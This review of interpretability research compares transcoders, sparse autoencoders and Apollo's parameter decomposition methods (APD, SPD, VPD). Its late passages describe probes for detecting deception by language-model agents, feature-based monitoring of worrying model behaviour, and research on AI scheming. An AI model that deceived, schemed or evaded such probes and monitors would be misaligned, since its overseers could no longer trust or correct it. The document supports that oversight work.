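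Both studies show that the usual scores can't establish that features come from the model. Neither tries Heimersheim's own idea of checking candidate features against the network's weights.

### Transcoders with a linear bypass

Bushnaq had suggested giving transcoders a linear bypass that is exempt from the sparsity penalty. If an MLP applies some linear transformation to every input, an ordinary transcoder has to use features to represent it every time. One commenter doubted that MLPs would do this, since later layers could absorb any linear step into their own weights.

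Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, tried the same design under the name *skip transcoder*:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2 .$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, and $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ is the bypass. The table compares skip transcoders with SAEs trained on the MLP's output and, where results exist, with ordinary transcoders. The explanation score is the percentage of examples on which a language model correctly judged whether highlighted words matched a feature's explanation.

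| Model | Active features | Score: SAE | Score: transcoder | Score: skip | Loss rise: SAE | Loss rise: transcoder | Loss rise: skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 86.9 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2 | – | 85.7 | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5 | – | 84.6 | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

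The bypass clearly improved performance on Pythia-160M and didn't make the features harder to explain. The size of the gain is less certain, because the ordinary transcoder oddly did worse with 64 active features than with 32. Paulo and colleagues left interpreting the bypass to future work, so part of the improvement comes from a component that nobody has explained. This matters if the goal is to reverse-engineer the whole layer.

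A later experiment also favours transcoders over SAEs. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model whose MLPs write a few vectors at a time from a known set of 8,192, so researchers can check what each method recovers. Transcoders did better on every metric in every configuration. A transcoder doesn't receive the MLP's output as input, so it can't simply encode that output sparsely. However, the MLPs in this model have the same mathematical form as a TopK transcoder, which gives transcoders an advantage they might not have on an ordinary network.

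### Sparse interactions between layers

Bushnaq and Heimersheim both wanted features in neighbouring layers to have few connections. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a way to train for this. Researchers train one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, and penalise the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output feature changes when each input feature changes slightly. This matrix would be huge for large dictionaries, but inactive features contribute nothing, so if each SAE has 32 active features, at most 1,024 entries are nonzero.

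*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works. Heimersheim mentored the project while he was at Apollo. The researchers cut more and more connections between two SAEs, using edge ablations much like the LIB project's, and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so lower is better.

The experiments mainly used a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. Jacobian SAEs improved the total score by 8.5% over ordinary SAEs. The score improved by 24.5% and 9.6% in the two middle layers but got worse in the first and last. The method works only across a single MLP, so it can't simplify connections that pass through attention.

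The researchers' own design, the *Staircase SAE*, lets each layer reuse the dictionary entries of all earlier layers, so a feature that passes through several layers unchanged can keep the same entry. Staircase SAEs improved the score by about 60%, but only when it was divided by the number of possible connections, which the design increases. For example, the SAEs on either side of the third block have three and four times the base number of features, giving twelve times as many possible connections. This alone would lower the relative score by 92%, even if the area under the curve stayed the same. Without the division, Staircase SAEs did better than ordinary ones across the first MLP block and worse across the other three.

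These results are a modest start. They concern SAEs, whereas Bushnaq and Heimersheim proposed sparse connections between transcoders. The experiments also didn't test Bushnaq's attribution penalty or his idea of transforming activations into the interaction basis before training.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic took another approach to connecting layers, tracing circuits with *cross-layer transcoders*. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, these take the input to one MLP and learn to predict contributions to the outputs of all the MLPs downstream. One dictionary entry could therefore cover a feature that a network builds up over several layers, which is what Goldowsky-Dill and Sharkey meant by cross-layer superposition. A reply in the list's comments describes a toy network that does this, computing logical ANDs with neurons from all its MLPs so that no single layer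 contains the answer. Cross-layer transcoders could represent such features, but their success doesn't prove that language models have any.

### Why Google DeepMind moved away from SAEs and Anthropic kept them

Sharkey had asked how well SAEs generalise to different kinds of data. In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind tested this by training classifiers, or *probes*, to detect harmful intent and then trying them on data unlike the training data. Probes that used SAE features did clearly worse than linear probes on the raw activations. The team announced that it was making SAE research a lower priority.

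Other studies had similar results. Chanin cites one in which SAE probes performed worse than ordinary logistic regression when data were scarce, labels were noisy or the test data differed from the training data. In another, SAEs were worse than prompting or simple steering vectors at changing a model's behaviour. None of these results answers Sharkey's related question of how easy it is to find adversarial examples for SAE features.

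Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that the harmful-intent result was weak evidence against SAEs in particular. He thought even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better, because a classifier based on a few clear concepts won't necessarily generalise better than one that uses all the available information. He thought the result should instead lower people's expectations of interpretability in general. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the probing result was only one of his reasons for doubting SAEs. SAEs also missed some features and merged others, and he thought a really good method wouldn't need such a long search for uses.

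In December 2025, Nanda argued in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that SAEs are good at suggesting hypotheses when researchers don't know what is going on in a model, but that simpler methods work better when they already know which concept they want to detect or change. This distinction explains much of the disagreement. His team now picks problems that matter for safety and checks its methods on measurable tasks, instead of trying to understand whole models.

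Anthropic mostly uses SAEs for the first purpose. According to Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, its researchers typically find transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly and look at which features were active. The active features can indicate general tendencies, such as distress or awareness of being tested. The researchers also use features to build graphs of how a behaviour arises. These graphs have limits, since the models Anthropic built from cross-layer transcoders in 2025 matched the original model's output only about half the time, according to Karvonen.

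Even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. Der and colleagues therefore tried averaging a model's activations over a whole turn of conversation before training an SAE on them. In one test, a model wrongly answered 95 when asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the new one concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge chose the new features as the better description of the turn 77% of the time. But the new features were less specific. They could be matched to the right turn out of ten in 74% of cases, compared with 95% for ordinary features. They still worked on turns 150 times longer than the average in training.

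Anthropic also uses SAE features as probes to monitor other transcripts. The two companies' conclusions do conflict on this use, because the researchers already know what they are looking for, and DeepMind's results suggest that a simple linear probe would work better in that case.

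## How the team's priorities changed

According to Apollo Research's *18-month update*, dated 13 December 2024, the interpretability team had spent the previous six months on a method for splitting up a network's parameters. The work therefore probably began around mid-June, a month before the team posted its list of 46 ideas, although "six months" may be a round figure. The list doesn't mention the method, but given this timing, the omission isn't evidence that nobody had thought of it. The timing also doesn't show that the team had already given up on SAEs, or that the list contained only ideas it had rejected.

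Apollo Research was "cautiously optimistic" about the method, which the team had tried only on toy models built to test its design choices. It also wrote that it had reduced the scope of its projects and was sharing work earlier, two changes it had planned after its first year.

Sharkey described the method's origins to Daniel Filan in episode 41 of the podcast AXRP. Bushnaq had been looking for a theoretical basis for decomposing networks, while Sharkey had been collecting problems with SAEs. He had also worked with several junior researchers on attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words. They could make some progress by adding an SAE or a transcoder in the right place, but he wanted a method that would work on any architecture without such adjustments.

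### The case against SAEs

The team set out its objections in two papers in January 2025. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the new method. The other paper was the review by Sharkey and colleagues, which Apollo put together for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. The review's 29 authors include researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the objections weren't only Apollo's, though the review is a synthesis and individual authors may disagree with parts of it.

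One complaint was that SAEs lose too much information. When researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million dictionary entries into GPT-4, the model did only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A larger dictionary reduces the error but takes more compute, and in the extreme case, a dictionary with a separate entry for each data point explains nothing.

That extreme case would be perfectly sparse, which is one reason to doubt that sparser explanations are easier to understand. Feature splitting and absorption are other reasons, though Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether splitting is a problem. The meta-SAE experiments, which broke an "Albert Einstein" feature into smaller parts, had also suggested that SAEs don't find basic units.

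SAEs also don't explain how features are arranged. The Einstein direction lies close to the directions for physics and for German things, but an SAE treats each direction as a separate item. Braun and colleagues think the Einstein direction is close to the physics direction because the network applies its physics-related computations to whatever points that way, but none of their experiments tests this.

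Finally, activations are the results of a computation that the weights perform. Even with a perfect list of features, researchers wouldn't know how the weights produce them. A better SAE couldn't fix this problem, though it might fix some of the others.

### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

A network's weights can be written as one long vector, $\theta^*$. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) looks for a set of vectors of the same length, called *parameter components*, that add up to it. Each component $P_c$ should be one mechanism, such as the part of the network that stores the fact that the sky is blue, which could be scattered over many neurons and layers. Deleting that component should change the output when the network needs the fact, but not otherwise.

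APD trains the components with three losses. The *faithfulness* loss makes them add up to the original weights:

$$L_{\text{faithfulness}} = \mathrm{MSE}\Big(\theta^*, \sum_c P_c\Big).$$

The *minimality* loss makes a few components sufficient for each input. APD first estimates how much each component contributes to the output, using gradient attributions much like those in Bushnaq's proposed sparsity penalty. It then adds up the $k$ components with the highest attributions, runs the network with this sum $\kappa(x)$ as its weights, and compares the outputs:

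$$L_{\text{minimality}} = D\big(f_{\theta^*}(x),\, f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between them.

A single component containing the whole network would satisfy both of these losses. The *simplicity* loss rules this out by favouring matrices of low rank. A rank-one matrix reads from one direction and writes to one direction, and a matrix of higher rank does several such things at once. In practice, APD penalises the singular values $\lambda$, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its directions:

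$$L_{\text{simplicity}} = \sum_c s_c(x) \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p ,$$

where $s_c(x)$ is 1 for the components in use and 0 for the rest, $l$ indexes the weight matrices, $m$ indexes the singular values of each, and $p$ is between 0 and 1.

The toy model of superposition shows how the losses fit together. It squeezes five features into two dimensions and tries to recover them:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

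$W$ has one column for each feature, and after training the columns often point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Suppose each column has length 1, each bias is −0.31, and only the first feature is present, with a value of 1. Then $W^\top W x$ is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31), where everything after the first number is interference from overlapping directions. Adding the bias and setting negative numbers to zero gives (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). (A trained network would have longer columns, to bring 0.69 closer to 1.)

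If every column of $W$ except the first is set to zero, $W^\top W x$ becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the final output is still (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). The network needs only one column for this input, so the natural components are five matrices that each contain one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. They add up to $W$, each present feature requires only one of them, and each has rank one. $W$ alone would do equally well on the first two losses, but it has rank two. Standard methods such as singular value decomposition couldn't find the five matrices, because they never return more components than the rank.

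APD found them. The columns it learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with the true ones but were about 11% too short. Braun and colleagues had to change how they computed attributions to make this case work, and they describe training on it as very brittle. A version with 40 features in ten dimensions was easier and gave similar results.

The second toy model has to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so each function uses several neurons and each neuron serves several functions. APD learned a component for each function. The output usually changed little when the researchers deleted half the components but kept the ones for the active inputs, and the error rose sharply when they deleted those too. Some components also partly computed a second function.

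In the third model, the 50 neurons are split between two layers. APD learned components that span both layers, which an ordinary SAE or transcoder can't do because it works on one layer at a time. However, more of the components mixed two functions.

### Costs and objections

Braun and colleagues considered APD suitable only for toy models. Every component uses as much memory as the whole network, and in the worst case the resources needed grow with the square of the number of parameters. The method often needed extensive tuning, especially of $k$, which nobody would know in advance for a real network. Gradient attributions also only approximate the effect of removing a component.

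Filan questioned the minimality loss, which limits how many components APD uses on each input but not how many it uses overall. APD might use components 1, 3 and 5 on one input and 2, 4 and 6 on another, even if the network does the same thing both times. Sharkey replied that training pulls each component towards what the network really does, so duplicates should merge. Filan pointed out that this assumes there is a correct decomposition to find. Sharkey was undecided about that, but thought the "true" mechanisms might just be the shortest and simplest description of the network.

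Sharkey also accepted that APD may not be able to split some networks into simpler components. In a network trained only on modular addition, every mechanism might be active on every input, and APD would return the original network. He called this "a bullet I'm willing to bite", because such networks are trained very differently from language models. He also conceded that the results depend on which inputs researchers use, and recommended using as broad a range as possible. He thought parameter decomposition might only replace the question of why features are arranged as they are with the same question about components.

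The paper's strongest argument for APD concerns feature splitting. If a layer applies the same linear transformation to every input, a transcoder can keep adding narrower features for particular inputs and become sparser each time. APD can't, because its components have to add up to the layer's actual weights. Sharkey described a test of this to Filan that put an extra linear step in the middle of the toy model of superposition, but he couldn't remember whether the team had got it to work.

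### Replacing attributions with random ablations

It hadn't worked with APD but did with its successor, SPD, according to Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, who introduced SPD in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025). SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one *subcomponents*, which take up far less memory than copies of the whole network. Researchers can later group subcomponents that work together.

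SPD also drops both attributions and $k$. For each subcomponent, a very small network predicts a *causal importance* $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number

$$m_c = g_c(x) + (1 - g_c(x))\, r_c , \qquad r_c \sim \mathcal{U}(0,1),$$

and trains the network's output to stay the same. If $g_c$ is 1, the subcomponent stays intact. If it is 0.95, SPD can shrink the subcomponent by up to 5%, and if it is 0, by any amount. Another loss pushes the importances towards zero. A subcomponent can therefore count as unimportant only if the network tolerates its partial or complete removal, in random combination with others. The idea is close to the team's earlier work on degeneracy, and Bushnaq and colleagues say that singular learning theory partly inspired it. Heimersheim first suggested training on an early version of this loss, which the team had been using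 only as a check.

On the toy model of superposition, the columns SPD learned matched the true ones almost exactly in both direction and length. In the version with the extra linear step, SPD used only two of the 20 subcomponents available for that step, the minimum for a matrix of rank two. SPD also worked on a model with its neurons spread over three layers, where APD had done poorly, though the results for the multi-layer models depended on the random seed.

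SPD also contradicted one of APD's results. In the model with 100 functions and 50 neurons, APD had split the output matrix into about 100 components, one for each function. Under SPD, the whole matrix is a single component that the network uses on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because $k$ was badly chosen. They had been unsure beforehand what the right answer was, so this part of the January result did not test APD against a known answer. SPD makes a similar mistake if the penalty on importance is too strong, but then the importances fall well below 1 and the reconstruction gets worse, so researchers can at least tell that something is wrong.

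### A small language model

In May 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, extended the method to a complete language model. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and the team trained it on ordinary text. It is the largest model the team has decomposed in full, apart from the matrices that convert words to vectors and back.

The new version, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), adds a search for the most damaging ablations to SPD's random ones. The choice of ablations matters because a fake decomposition could invent a separate component for every training example and mark only that component as important for that example. If researchers always deleted all the unimportant components together, this decomposition would reproduce every output perfectly while explaining nothing. Leaving any of those components switched on would interfere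 with the output and ruin it. VPD also penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs, because a single rank-one matrix can sometimes perform several unrelated functions.

VPD used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which 205 were important at an average position in the text. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained it with half to four times as many subcomponents available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used almost all their dictionary entries, regardless of dictionary size. This is much better evidence against feature splitting than the toy models provided. The team had seen the same pattern in a smaller model trained on SimpleStories, a 2025 dataset of synthetic stories similar to the improved TinyStories that Braun had proposed in the list.

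The comparison with transcoders on accuracy is less clear. When the researchers replaced all four MLPs with each method's reconstruction, loss rose less with VPD at the same level of sparsity, under all three ways of counting active parts. But they had trained VPD to preserve the model's output and the transcoders to preserve activations at each layer. When they trained both methods on matching objectives, VPD was no longer better across the board, though it still did better when the test differed from the training objective. After the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, VPD's subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as the features of normally trained transcoders.

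VPD also has a reconstruction problem. With only the important subcomponents switched on, the model did as well as one trained with 8% to 12% of the compute, close to the 10% the team had criticised in the GPT-4 SAE. In VPD's favour, its figure comes from decomposing all four layers at once, while the SAE replaced activations at a single layer of a much larger model.

Attention layers were easier to analyse with VPD than they had been with SAEs. The subcomponents VPD found there had recognisable roles, such as responding to "and", "or" and "but", and most were spread over several attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer.

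The researchers also traced how the model predicts "her" in "The princess lost her crown". Six subcomponents were enough to raise the probability of "her" from 59% to 90%. They formed two paths, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other indicating that a pronoun is likely after "lost". But when the researchers searched for the worst way to switch the other subcomponents partly back on, the probability fell below 0.05%. For a fuller explanation with 150 subcomponents, the same test still reduced the probability to 44%. Bushnaq and colleagues think many published circuits may have the same weakness, because other researchers rarely run a test like this.

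The team also edited the model by hand, rewriting one subcomponent so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, though they had picked a task that looked easy, and ordinary finetuning on 947 examples produced the same behavior with fewer side effects.

Their decomposition isn't very robust either. After 20 steps of searching for damaging ablations, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, compared with 67 when they set all the weight matrices to zero. They don't know how much robustness a good explanation needs, because full robustness might rule out useful short descriptions. Even so, in their post about the paper (narrated by LessWrong (Curated & Popular), 2026), they called the approach "more-or-less ready" for large-scale use on models people care about. The evidence for that prediction is limited, since it comes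 from one small model.

### Deception probes and the move to Goodfire

Apollo's interpretability team also had an applied project in late 2024 to detect deception by language models acting as agents. The project used simple probes, so it didn't need a complete decomposition of the network. The main question was whether the probes would still work in realistic settings. In its December update, Apollo tentatively concluded that probes could be one safeguard among several but weren't reliable enough on their own. It planned to publish the full results in early 2025.

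At that time, Apollo also wanted to expand its interpretability work and was looking for a large funder. It thought most research in the field followed the big AI companies' research directions. It hoped to become an independent centre for improving and criticising the field's methods, including some it had helped develop.

Three of the list's five contributors left Apollo. Sharkey, Bushnaq and Braun gave Apollo as their affiliation in January 2025 and Goodfire, a company that researches interpretability, in June. Bushnaq and Braun had done most of their work on SPD while still at Apollo. In an interview, Filan introduced Sharkey, an Apollo co-founder, as having recently left. Neither the SPD paper nor the interview explains why they moved. Heimersheim and Goldowsky-Dill did not co-author either of the later decomposition papers.

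Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes work on scheming (AI systems secretly pursuing goals of their own), monitoring coding agents and governance, but doesn't mention an interpretability team. The update explains a different change. Apollo now puts research on how scheming arises ahead of testing current models, because it can't learn from such tests what the next generation will do.
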